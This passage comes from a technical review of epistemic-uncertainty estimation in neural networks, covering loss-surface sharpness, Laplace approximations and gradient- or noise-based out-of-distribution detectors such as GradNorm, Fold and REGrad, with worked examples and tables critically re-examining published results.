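Each of these measures gives one number for a whole trained network, regardless of the test input, but epistemic uncertainty differs from one prediction to the next. A network can therefore be at a sharp minimum even when the data don't constrain many of its predictions. In the two-weight model with 100 examples at (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both about 100, so the minimum is sharp, but the data don't constrain the prediction at (0, 1) at all. This happens because sharpness measures depend mostly on the large eigenvalues, whereas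 large posterior variances come from the small ones.

Part of the conflict comes only from how the loss is scaled. The Laplace approximation sums the loss over the training examples, so the curvature grows as data accumulate. Studies of sharpness often average the loss instead, which removes this growth.

### One function, two curvatures

Sharpness also depends on which weights represent a function. Take the network f = a·relu(b·x), where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, with half the squared error as the loss and a single training point, x = 1, y = 1. All pairs of positive weights with ab = 1 fit this point perfectly and compute the same function. For positive x, the gradient of the output with respect to (a, b) is g = (bx, ax). At a perfect fit, the Hessian of the loss is the outer product of (b, a) with itself, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b², which varies among these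 pairs.

| Quantity | (a, b) = (1, 1) | (a, b) = (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace, also the largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in the loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Variance at x under unit isotropic noise, to first order | 2x² | 100.01x² |
| gᵀH⁺g | x² | x² |

H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. The last row stays the same because the rescaling changes both the gradient and the Hessian, and the two effects cancel. Nothing cancels the effect on the isotropic-noise score, so it rises fiftyfold even though the function hasn't changed.

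The rescaling argument comes from Dinh and colleagues, who prove it for ReLU networks in general. Rescaling can turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into one that makes the same predictions on every input but whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. They also show that the volume of the region with nearly the same loss is no better as a measure of flatness, because it is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights. They point out that input gradients also depend on the units of the input, so a score based on them can change when someone rescales the pixels.

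The pseudo-inverse doesn't solve the problem for uncertainty scores, because it assigns no variance to flat directions, where missing knowledge shows up. For example, suppose f = a·relu(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) is trained only on the input (1, 0) with the label 1. The weights (a, b₁, b₂) = (1, 1, 0) and (10, 0.1, 0) give the same function. The data do not determine b₂, which affects the prediction at (1, 1), yet the pseudo-inverse gives that input the same variance as the training input. The Local Ensembles score does account for the uncertainty in b₂, but at (1, 1) it is 1 for the first set of weights and 10 for the second. The Laplace variance there, with α = 1, rises from 1.67 to about 101.

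Ordinary training gives some protection, because the usual penalty on large weights favours (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, over (10, 0.1), whose squared length is 100.01. Dinh and colleagues construct their extreme minima by hand and don't show that training finds them. They accept that, among the minima training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. Even so, the sizes of two networks' scores are hard to compare unless their weights are on a similar scale.

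Flatness does not guarantee generalisation even when the weights have not been rescaled. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks and proves that flatness implies generalisation in some settings. In other settings, some of the flattest networks failed to generalise. Algorithms that minimise sharpness sometimes also failed to find networks that generalise there, and sometimes succeeded.

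### Why samples from a Laplace posterior fit badly

The same toy network accounts for an odd fact about the Laplace approximation. Weights drawn from its Gaussian often give much worse predictions than the trained network, even on the training data. The fit recovers if the user puts the same samples into a linear approximation of the network around the trained weights. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) explains why adding this second approximation helps.

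At (1, 1), the flat direction is (1, −1). This direction is tangent to the curve ab = 1, where the weights fit perfectly, so moving along it leaves the curve. A step to (2, 0) has a length of 1.41 and reduces the output to zero. With a prior precision of 0.1, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 3.2 in this direction, so roughly two in three samples move farther than 1.41 along it. These movements don't affect the linear approximation of the network, because its output is constant along (1, −1).

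A large network has far more of these flat directions. The Laplace variance in each is 1/α, which comes entirely from the prior. Roy and colleagues found that the poor fit became less severe when they kept the number of weights fixed and added training data, which leaves fewer flat directions. A stronger prior also keeps the samples close to the trained weights, but it shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to nothing.

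Their remedy replaces the single Gaussian jump with many small random steps and recomputes the Gauss-Newton matrix after each one, so the path can follow the curve. The linearised Laplace approximation corresponds to taking one step. In the version they tested, which they call Laplace diffusion, the steps go only in directions that change the training predictions. The table compares it with the two older methods on networks with 44,000 weights (digits and clothing) and 270,000 weights (CIFAR-10).

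| Test | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, digits | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy, clothing | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| AUROC, digits / clothing | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| AUROC, clothing / digits | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Sampled Laplace performs at chance on the first two datasets, both at classifying and at detecting foreign inputs. It does better on CIFAR-10 partly because Roy and colleagues had to use a strong prior there to get meaningful samples. Diffusion clearly outperforms linearising on the small networks, but its advantage in detection almost disappears on the larger one. The reported average negative log-likelihood of 0.001 on clothing can't be right, because accuracy there is 90.6% and every wrong answer contributes at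 least 0.69 to the sum being averaged.

The method also multiplies the running time by a constant factor. It needs the true Gauss-Newton matrix, because the diagonal and block-diagonal versions that make Laplace approximations computationally practical break the invariance that motivates the method. Restricting the Gaussian to the last layer is another way to avoid the problem, since the logits are linear in those weights and sampling and linearising therefore give the same result.

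Roy and colleagues also describe a random walk restricted to weights that leave the training predictions unchanged. They prove that the variance of its predictions is zero at every training input. At a new input, the variance is positive if some smooth path through those weights changes the prediction. This is very close to the idea of an underdetermined prediction, though their image benchmarks used the other version.

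The proof also shows that a flat direction is evidence of ignorance only if moving along it changes the prediction at some input. Trading a against b changes no prediction at any input, whereas changing b₂ in the two-input network does not change the training prediction but does change the prediction at (1, 1). Sharpness measures treat these two changes alike. The gradient g at the test input distinguishes them because it is always perpendicular to the trade between a and b, but at (1, 1) it has a component along b₂.

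### Uncertain weights, certain predictions

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the harmless flat directions, unlike the others, remain however much data there is, at least in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A penalty on large weights fixes the balance between a and b, but it leaves the order of the hidden units arbitrary. If the network has more units than it needs, the penalty also doesn't determine how the function is divided among them.

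Suppose one unit with a = b = 1 is enough, but the network has two. Let both weights of one unit be √c and both weights of the other be √(1 − c). The units then contribute c·relu(x) and (1 − c)·relu(x). For any c between 0 and 1, these add up to relu(x) and the squared length of all the weights is 2, so neither the data nor the penalty can determine c. Rügamer derives the distribution of c in the limit of unlimited data, and its spread stays above zero. But the variance of the prediction goes to zero once the posterior has settled on a single function.

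Rügamer tested this on data generated by a known network with five inputs and five hidden units, using 64 to 16,384 examples and long-run sampling from the posterior. When the model was the same size as the known network, its predictions converged to the true function as the data grew, but the total variance of its weights stayed constant. All of the remaining variance came from the arbitrary order of the units, and the variance within any one ordering vanished. In wider models, with up to 40 units, how the function was divided among the units closely matched the predicted distribution.

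Rügamer counts this permanent spread as epistemic uncertainty. This is a choice of definition, and it fits poorly with the usual one, because more data cannot reduce the spread and no prediction depends on it. The spread does matter to methods that operate on the weights directly. In a continual-learning experiment, where a network learns tasks one after another, it distorted the estimates of which weights were important and made the updates too cautious. A network with spare units normally has a wide posterior, however much data it has seen, so for predictions the width alone is not a sign of ignorance.

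### Networks trained to be flat

Preferring flat minima and measuring uncertainty are compatible, and Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*, do both at once. Their posterior replaces the loss at each weight setting with the highest loss within a distance ρ of it:

p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−λ max L(θ′)) p(θ), with the maximum over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

Here λ is a constant that sets how much weight the loss gets relative to the prior p(θ). Weights in a narrow valley get lower probability because a short step from them leads to a high loss. In practice, the algorithm takes one step in the direction that increases the loss and uses the gradient there to update the original weights.

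Nguyen and colleagues added this change to several existing Bayesian methods and tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With Monte Carlo dropout, which samples predictions by switching off random units, the change raised one network's accuracy from 79.5% to 81.1% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.9 percentage points to 5.1. For a deep ensemble, the gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. With SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in training, the gap fell from 5.9 points to 3.5 on that network but rose from 1.1 to 2.0 on another. Their claim in the abstract of an improvement on all metrics is therefore a little too strong.

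The benefit carried over to CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects, where the average gap for SWAG fell from 4.5 to 2.0 points and accuracy hardly changed. These accuracy and calibration results are fair evidence that flat networks are good predictors, but they don't show whether the uncertainty rises where training data are missing.

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) uses an identity that helps reconcile the two views of flatness. When a network fits its training data perfectly under half the squared error, the trace of the averaged Hessian equals the average squared length of the parameter gradient over the training inputs. The squared length at each input is the sensitivity score under isotropic noise. Training for a low trace therefore lowers the score at familiar inputs, where a good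 score should be low. The trace does not measure how far the score falls at unfamiliar inputs.

Flatness in the weights also limits sensitivity to the input. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so a change in x and a change in W affect the output through the same later layers. Chen and colleagues use this to derive the bound

average ‖∂f/∂x‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × √(average of 1/‖x‖²) × √trace

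where the averages run over the training inputs and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. In the toy network the input gradient at x = 1 is 1 for both sets of weights, and the bound is 1.41 for (1, 1) and 1.00 for (10, 0.1). The trace rises fiftyfold and the sensitivity to the input stays the same, so comparing traces without the weight norms can mislead.

The relationship between sharpness and input sensitivity is easier to see within a single training run, where the norms change less. Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the two fell together once the network fitted the data almost perfectly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered both. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, the two were generally correlated, with a few clusters of exceptions, but only after normalisation for scale.

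They describe low input sensitivity as compression because the network maps nearby inputs to nearby internal representations. In their experiments, sharpness tracked compression more closely than it tracked the gap between training and test performance, and flatter networks did not always have better test accuracy. One reason they suggest is that compression protects against small random disturbances but can also erase differences that matter. The same loss would affect a sensitivity score, because a network that maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same representation as a familiar one can give a stable but wrong answer.

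## Do gradients and curvature at one input add to the model's own confidence?

Chen and colleagues averaged the squared length of the parameter gradient over the training inputs. Other researchers compute a gradient at a single test input and use its size as a score, which needs no training data. But the gradient of a loss requires a label, which a test input lacks, so they have to supply one.

Two well-known gradient-based methods are based on opposite expectations. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) expect larger gradients on unfamiliar inputs. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) expect smaller ones and call their score GradNorm. Both methods compute the gradient using a label that favours no class.

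### Why the two scores point in opposite directions

Lee and AlRegib use a label that marks every class as correct at once, unlike any training label. They reason that a network already has the features it needs for a familiar image, so it would only have to connect them to the new label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also have to learn new features, which requires a larger update. Their loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and they record the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights. In a network trained on handwritten digits, these values were generally much larger for photographs and house numbers than for handwritten digits.

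Their final score comes from a small second network, which they train to tell familiar from unfamiliar images by these lengths, using 40% of the images from both sets. It separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.883 for the classifier's own confidence. But a detector trained this way can learn whether longer or shorter lengths indicate an unfamiliar image, and its training data includes examples of the images it is supposed to detect. When Huang and colleagues trained it on random noise instead of real unfamiliar images, it scored 0.783 on a benchmark built around ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, while GradNorm scored 0.863.

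GradNorm uses a uniform label, which gives each of the C classes the probability 1/C. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the softmax output is from this label. The score is the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Huang and colleagues reason that a familiar image gets a confident prediction, which is far from uniform and so produces a large gradient.

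A short calculation shows why the label matters so much. The last layer computes the logits z = Wh, ignoring constants. For a softmax classifier and a target distribution t, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to W is (p − t)hᵀ. Its absolute entries add up to

‖h‖₁ × Σ |p_k − t_k|

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h. The table gives the second factor for two predictions and two choices of target.

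| Target | p = (0.5, 0.5) | p = (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as in GradNorm | 0 | 0.98 |
| The predicted class | 1 | 0.02 |

Changing the target reverses which inputs have larger gradients. Huang and colleagues saw the same reversal on real images. When they used the predicted class as the label, gradients were smaller on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, although the two groups overlapped heavily.

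The all-ones label gives different results again because binary cross-entropy depends on the overall level of the logits, while softmax doesn't. The logits (0, 0) and (−4, −4) both give p = (0.5, 0.5), so GradNorm is zero for both. With the all-ones label and the same features h, the squared last-layer gradient is almost four times as large for (−4, −4). An unfamiliar image that activates no class can therefore have a large gradient with the all-ones label and a GradNorm of zero, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

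Papers still confuse these scores. For example, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes GradNorm as an input gradient for the predicted label that grows on unfamiliar images, but that is a different score, and GradNorm gets smaller on unfamiliar images.

### What a last-layer score contains

One way to avoid an arbitrary label is to let the network supply it. Draw the label y from the predicted probabilities p, compute the squared length of the gradient, and average over the draws. If e_y is the vector with a 1 for class y and zeros elsewhere, the squared length for one label is ‖h‖² × ‖p − e_y‖². Expanding the second factor gives Σp_k² − 2p_y + 1, and the average of p_y is Σp_k². The expected squared gradient norm is therefore

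‖h‖² × (1 − Σ p_k²) = ‖h‖² × Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

Per-input curvature leads to the same expression. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ for every label. Because the logits are linear in W, the Hessian for the last layer is the Kronecker product of this matrix with hhᵀ. The trace of a Kronecker product is the product of the two traces, so the trace of the Hessian is ‖h‖² Σp_k(1 − p_k).

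So both scores equal the size of the features, ‖h‖², multiplied by the spread of the output. The spread is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/C, when all C classes are equally likely. With ‖h‖² = 10, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) scores 5 and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) scores about 0.2.

This expression depends on the training data only through the trained weights. Two inputs with the same predicted probabilities and feature vectors of the same length get the same score, even if one vector points in a direction common in training and the other in a direction that never occurred. The last-layer Laplace score distinguishes them because it compares the feature vector h with the training features. The expression also gives a high score to a coin toss whose probabilities the network has learned perfectly.

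### Testing the factors separately

When a gradient score is the product of two numbers that the network already computes, each can be tested alone. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) does this for GradNorm and for a new score, ExGrad. ExGrad is the expected sum of absolute gradients when the label is drawn from the network's own probabilities, p_k. For the last layer, it equals 2‖h‖₁ × Σp_k(1 − p_k).

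They tested the scores on all six ordered pairs of three datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), and on ImageNet with four out-of-distribution datasets. The table gives average AUROCs. Its energy score is log Σexp(z_k), which tends to be larger for familiar inputs.

| Score | Needs a gradient by definition | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Yes | 0.906 | 0.864 |
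| Its output factor, Σ\|p_k − 1/C\| | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| ExGrad, last layer | Yes | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Its output factor, Σp_k(1 − p_k) | No | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy × ‖h‖₁ | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small pairs, each output factor alone did better than the gradient score it came from, including the all-layer version of ExGrad, which scored 0.926. The expected squared gradient norm derived above scored 0.919 for the last layer, so multiplying the plain output spread by ‖h‖² made it slightly worse. These gaps are small compared with the variation between pairs, and on some pairs the gradient score did better. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the foreign one, for example, GradNorm scored 0.995 and its output factor 0.948. The results are stronger evidence that the gradient is unnecessary than that the output alone is best.

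On ImageNet, feature size helped GradNorm, but an ordinary forward pass already provides it. Multiplying feature size by the energy score worked better than GradNorm and required no gradient. Igoe and colleagues reached 0.917 by measuring the size of h with a different norm, but they chose that norm using the test images.

Feature size helps GradNorm and hurts ExGrad because familiar images tend to have larger features. Familiar images also have a larger output factor in GradNorm, so the two reinforce each other. In ExGrad and the curvature trace, the output factor is smaller for familiar images, so the larger features counteract it. This can't be the full explanation, because reversing the output factor to 1 − Σp_k(1 − p_k) before multiplying by ‖h‖₁ gave only 0.748. Igoe and colleagues suspect that the large number of classes contributes.

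Huang and colleagues had already published the factorisation of GradNorm into feature size and an output factor, and they considered it a strength. In their ImageNet test, feature size alone scored 0.747, the output factor 0.817 and the product 0.863. The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about whether the gradient deserves credit for the result. The later group's view that it doesn't seems right, since anyone who knows the two factors can multiply them without computing a gradient.

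The factorisation covers only the last layer, so gradients of earlier layers could contain more information, but they have added little when reduced to a single norm. For GradNorm on ImageNet, using the gradients of all the weights instead of only the last layer's lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.811, and the first block of layers alone scored 0.764.

Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation more directly. They added one training example from each class to the loss, so that fitting it would require a real mapping from images to classes. If gradients measure how much the features have to change, whole-network gradients should then do better than last-layer ones. They did worse, averaging 0.787 compared with 0.925. But the entire gap comes from the network trained on CIFAR-10, where the whole-network version was at chance on both pairs. On the other four pairs, both versions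 averaged 0.93. The experiment does not support the explanation, but it is weaker evidence against it than it appears from the averages.

### Curvature across the whole network

Park and colleagues measured Hessian curvature across every layer. It rises from familiar to near to far images, which seems like something that confidence alone might miss. The trace rises less regularly than the largest eigenvalue. On CIFAR-100, the trace more than doubles between familiar and near images, from 10,578 to 25,447, but is only slightly higher for far images, at 26,034.

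Park and colleagues don't state which label they used to compute the full Hessian for foreign images, which have no true class. The choice of label doesn't affect the trace. The Hessian has a Gauss-Newton part, which depends on p but not on the label, and a second part that multiplies each logit's error by that logit's second derivatives. In a ReLU network with fixed normalisation statistics, each logit is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the second part adds nothing to the diagonal. But the largest eigenvalue also depends on the off-diagonal entries, so an arbitrary label could account for some of its rise.

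By the same argument, the trace at one input equals the expected squared gradient norm over all the weights. Igoe and colleagues also tested this score. It reached 0.921 on their six small pairs, compared with 0.933 for the output spread alone.

Park and colleagues turned their observation into a detector called Fold, which replaces the full Hessian with a much smaller matrix, the second derivative with respect to the last hidden vector h. Their loss for this is log Σexp(z_k), which needs no label. If w_k is the weight vector of class k, and w̄ is the average of these vectors weighted by p, the trace works out as

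Σ p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖²

The trace is the output spread, adjusted for how much the competing classes' weight vectors differ. With two classes it becomes p₁p₂‖w₁ − w₂‖², so an even split between two dog breeds with similar weight vectors scores much lower than one between a dog and a lorry. If all the weight vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the trace is a constant times Σp_k(1 − p_k).

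Park and colleagues compared this trace with the trace of the curvature at the logits, which is exactly Σp_k(1 − p_k). Both had an AUROC of 0.925 on CIFAR-10. Including the weight vectors raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.819 on CIFAR-100, from 0.864 to 0.887 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and from 0.841 to 0.857 on the full ImageNet. The geometry of the classes seems to add some information when there are many classes.

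Large features produce large logits, which push the softmax towards certainty and the curvature towards zero. Fold therefore also divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, before computing the trace. This in effect gives each input its own temperature. One can also rescale h this way before computing the highest softmax probability, the simplest measure of confidence.

| Normalisation of h | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Fold, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, ImageNet-200 | Fold, ImageNet-200 |
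|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| Partial | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Full (α = 1) | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.622 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the normalisation, and plain confidence gets most of the same gain when it is normalised. With the best normalisation for each score, Fold leads plain confidence by about half a percentage point or less on either dataset. Curvature therefore adds only a small improvement, although Fold takes little more computation than a forward pass.

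Averaged over four benchmarks, Fold scored 0.872, compared with 0.844 for unnormalised confidence and 0.863 for the best earlier method, ReAct, which clips unusually large features before computing the energy score. The 1.63-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from combining Fold with ReAct, which scored 0.879. Both Fold and the combination use foreign validation images to choose α. AutoFold chooses α from familiar images alone, by deleting the logit of the true class and using the result as a stand-in for a foreign input. It scored 0.862, so Fold loses its advantage over ReAct when α is chosen without foreign images.

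For a simplified case with two classes and Gaussian features, Park and colleagues prove that the expected trace is at least as large on foreign inputs as on familiar ones. The theorem requires that the average logit of a foreign cluster is no farther from zero than that of a familiar one. In effect, it assumes that the classifier is no more confident about foreign inputs than familiar ones, so it can't show that curvature can be used to detect foreign inputs that confidence can't.

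### Using the direction of the gradient

The norm of a gradient discards its direction, which could be compared with the training data. In *GradOrth*, Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023) collect last-layer features from a few training images per class, find the main directions among them, and project the last-layer gradient of a test image onto these directions. If the projection is short, they classify the image as foreign. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of foreign images wrongly accepted was 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points lower than with strong earlier methods.

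Because the gradient is (p − t)hᵀ, its projection has length ‖p − t‖ × ‖Ph‖, where Ph is the part of h that lies in the training directions. The objection therefore only partly applies to GradOrth, which uses information that neither confidence nor feature size contains. However, that information comes from the features, and taking the gradient again only multiplies two known quantities.

Measuring the part of h inside the training directions also has a weakness. If all training features lie along the first axis, the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4) have the same projection, so with equal output factors GradOrth can't separate them, although the second lies mostly outside the training directions. The remainder has length 0 for the first vector and 4 for the second. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that this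 length is an imperfect score too, since familiar images usually have larger features and so can leave larger remainders. Dividing it by ‖h‖ reduces the problem and gives 0 and 0.8 here.

Gradients of the whole network are harder to reduce to features. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) compute the gradient of the energy score over all layers, which needs no label, and project it onto the principal directions of the training gradients. They feed the resulting few hundred or a thousand numbers per image into existing detectors in place of the last hidden vector. For very large networks, they use the average gradient of each class as the directions instead. *GradPCA* (2025) also uses class averages, because examples of one class come to have similar gradients during training. But these averages summarize the gradients only roughly.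 In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the part of a training gradient that ten class averages did not capture was 66% as long as the full gradient, compared with 8% for 200 principal directions.

With ReAct as the detector on ImageNet, replacing features with gradients raised the average AUROC on all four networks tested:

| Network | Features | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
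| MobileNet-v2 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Vision transformer | 0.920 | 0.957 |

The ResNet50 result depends on one foreign collection, Places, which the gradients separated perfectly. Without Places, the averages are 0.938 for features and 0.939 for gradients. The perfect score may come from some quirk of the image files or the processing, since no other network came close to it on Places, and the ResNet50 gradients did worse than features on SUN, another collection of scenes (0.905 compared with 0.944).

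The gains on the other networks are more convincing. The factorisation into ‖h‖ and p can't explain them, because these gradients include direction and come from every layer. The gains may still come more from the extra layers than from differentiation. The features in the comparison come only from the last hidden layer, so a fairer baseline would be a detector that uses features from all layers, compressed against the training data in the same way.

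## Can random noise on the weights or the input replace the training data?

People who download a trained network often don't have its training data, so they can't compare a gradient with the gradients from training. A simple alternative is to add Gaussian noise of a fixed size σ to all the weights, or to the pixels of the test image, and measure how far the predicted probabilities move. Wang and Ji run the network 100 times with different noise and average the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without noise. They also give the main theoretical defence of such methods, arguing that epistemic uncertainty can be estimated from one trained network without its training data.

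For small noise, a short formula gives this average. The first-order term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gains of some classes cancel the losses of others. The second-order term is

average divergence ≈ ½σ² × Σ p_k ‖∇ log p_k‖²

where the gradient is taken with respect to whatever receives the noise. With weight noise, the sum is the expected squared gradient norm, so 100 noisy runs estimate a number that the previous section found to add little to the network's own confidence.

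Input noise can add no information beyond the classifier's confidence. In a two-class linear classifier, where w·x is the logit of one class and p is its probability, the sum is p(1 − p)‖x‖² for weight noise and p(1 − p)‖w‖² for input noise. Because ‖w‖ is the same for every input, small input noise ranks the inputs exactly as confidence does.

### Wang and Ji's propositions in a linear model

Wang and Ji make three main claims in their defence: that isotropic weight noise approximates the posterior when data is unlimited, that small changes to the weights and small changes to the input are interchangeable, and that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights vanishes on familiar inputs.

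The regression model f = w·x is simple enough that we can check all three. Let w = (2, 1), and suppose the training set has 10,000 examples with a noise variance of 1. The two features are uncorrelated, with typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. Without a prior, the posterior variances of the two weights are 0.0001 and 0.01. The table uses σ = 0.1 for both kinds of noise.

| Quantity | x = (1, 0) | x = (0, 1) | x = (3, 0) |
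|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance of f | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Length of the weight gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Variance under weight noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Variance under input noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Input noise that would match the weight noise | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.134 |

The data constrain (0, 1) the least, but weight noise gives it the same score as (1, 0) and a lower score than (3, 0). With a hundred times more data, the values in the first row would be 100 times smaller and the other rows would not change.

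The proof that weight noise approximates the posterior uses the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose covariance shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. Wang and Ji point out that σ²I also shrinks to zero as σ does, and conclude that the two distributions become the same. But two Gaussians that shrink at the same rate stay as different as they were. In the example, one weight's posterior variance is always 100 times the other's, while σ²I gives both weights the same variance. Wang and Ji's error bound includes a divergence between the two Gaussians. Here that divergence is at least 1.6 for every σ and every amount of data, which adds at least 0.9 to a bound on a distance that can't exceed 1.

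They accept that their conditions are hard to meet and say that convergence is good when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet18, has about 11 million weights, so this would take far more than 10¹⁴ training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. A defender of the method must instead assume that the training data constrain all relevant directions in weight space about equally. To rank inputs correctly, it's enough that the true variance is roughly proportional to the squared gradient length across the test inputs.

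This assumption can hold well enough to be useful. Grünefeld and colleagues cite two studies of out-of-distribution detection in its favour. Bergamin and colleagues found that the identity matrix was competitive with more elaborate approximations to the Hessian, and Zhdanov and colleagues found that it outperformed standard last-layer Laplace approximations. Neither result shows that the identity matrix resembles the posterior.

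Weight and input changes are interchangeable for a single input. In the linear model, a weight change Δw has the same effect as any input step Δx with w·Δx = Δw·x, and such a step always exists if w isn't zero. But to match weight noise of size σ, the input noise must have size σ‖x‖/‖w‖, which depends on x and is three times as large at (3, 0) as at (1, 0). Wang and Ji use the same size of input noise everywhere, so the score in this model doesn't depend on x. Fixing this would require adjusting the noise for each input, and computing the right size already requires the weight gradient.

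In the reverse direction, every input step corresponds to some change in the first layer's weights, but that change may ruin the fit to the training data. For example, at a familiar input, a step along w corresponds to a weight change that alters a prediction the training data already determine.

The claim about vanishing gradients is false for the output of the linear model, because the gradient of that output with respect to the weights is x. Wang and Ji's proof covers the gradient of log p(y|x) for the correct label y. It assumes unlimited data around the input, all with the same label, and a network flexible enough to fit each neighbourhood perfectly. Under these assumptions the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and the gradient vanishes because the prediction is certain. If the labels are coin tosses, the gradients for the two labels cancel on average, but neither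 is zero. The proof also doesn't rule out a vanishing gradient on an unfamiliar input that the network classifies with complete confidence.

Wang and Ji also prove that ExGrad, the expected gradient norm, gives an upper bound on the divergence under weight noise. The bound is loose for small noise, because it shrinks in proportion to σ while the divergence shrinks in proportion to σ².

### REGrad

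Wang and Ji's own method, REGrad, modifies ExGrad in three ways. It uses squared gradient lengths and weights each class by the square root of its probability:

Σ √p_k ‖∇ log p_k‖²

A class with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 0.1, so unlikely classes still contribute. REGrad also multiplies the gradient length of layer l by exp(λl), which favours the later layers. With λ = 0.2, a layer gets about 7.4 times as much weight as one ten layers earlier. REGrad averages each gradient over the test image and 100 copies of it with slight pixel noise, to smooth out irregularities.

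The table gives the AUROCs for detecting foreign images, averaged over three runs. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes and needs no disturbance. Inserted dropout switches off random units just before the last layer. The Laplace approximation covers only the last layer and is the only method here that uses the training data.

| Familiar / foreign images | Entropy | Input noise | Weight noise | Inserted dropout | ExGrad | Laplace | REGrad |
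|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / handwritten characters | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN (scenes) | 0.898 | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.911 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.807 | 0.911 |
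| House numbers / CIFAR-100 | 0.891 | 0.740 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 0.534 | 0.865 | 0.510 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN (scenes) | 0.423 | 0.411 | 0.394 | 0.594 | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.791 |

Weight noise is within three percentage points of entropy on every pair, as expected from a score that depends so heavily on confidence. Input noise is erratic. It has the best result on CIFAR-10 against house numbers but is worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 against LSUN. Averaged over all eight pairs, input noise scores 0.805 and weight noise 0.802, both slightly below entropy at 0.811.

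REGrad averages 0.911 and beats the Laplace approximation on every pair without using the training data. Most of its lead over entropy comes from the network trained on CIFAR-100. On the other six pairs, REGrad averages 0.936 and entropy 0.922. The CIFAR-100 network is unusual, since entropy normally scores much higher than 0.423 on such tasks. When Wang and Ji replaced it with a vision transformer, the score for weight noise rose from 0.510 to 0.844 on house numbers and from 0.394 to 0.857 on scenes. REGrad still scored higher, at 0.902 and 0.884, but Wang and Ji give no entropy scores for the transformer.

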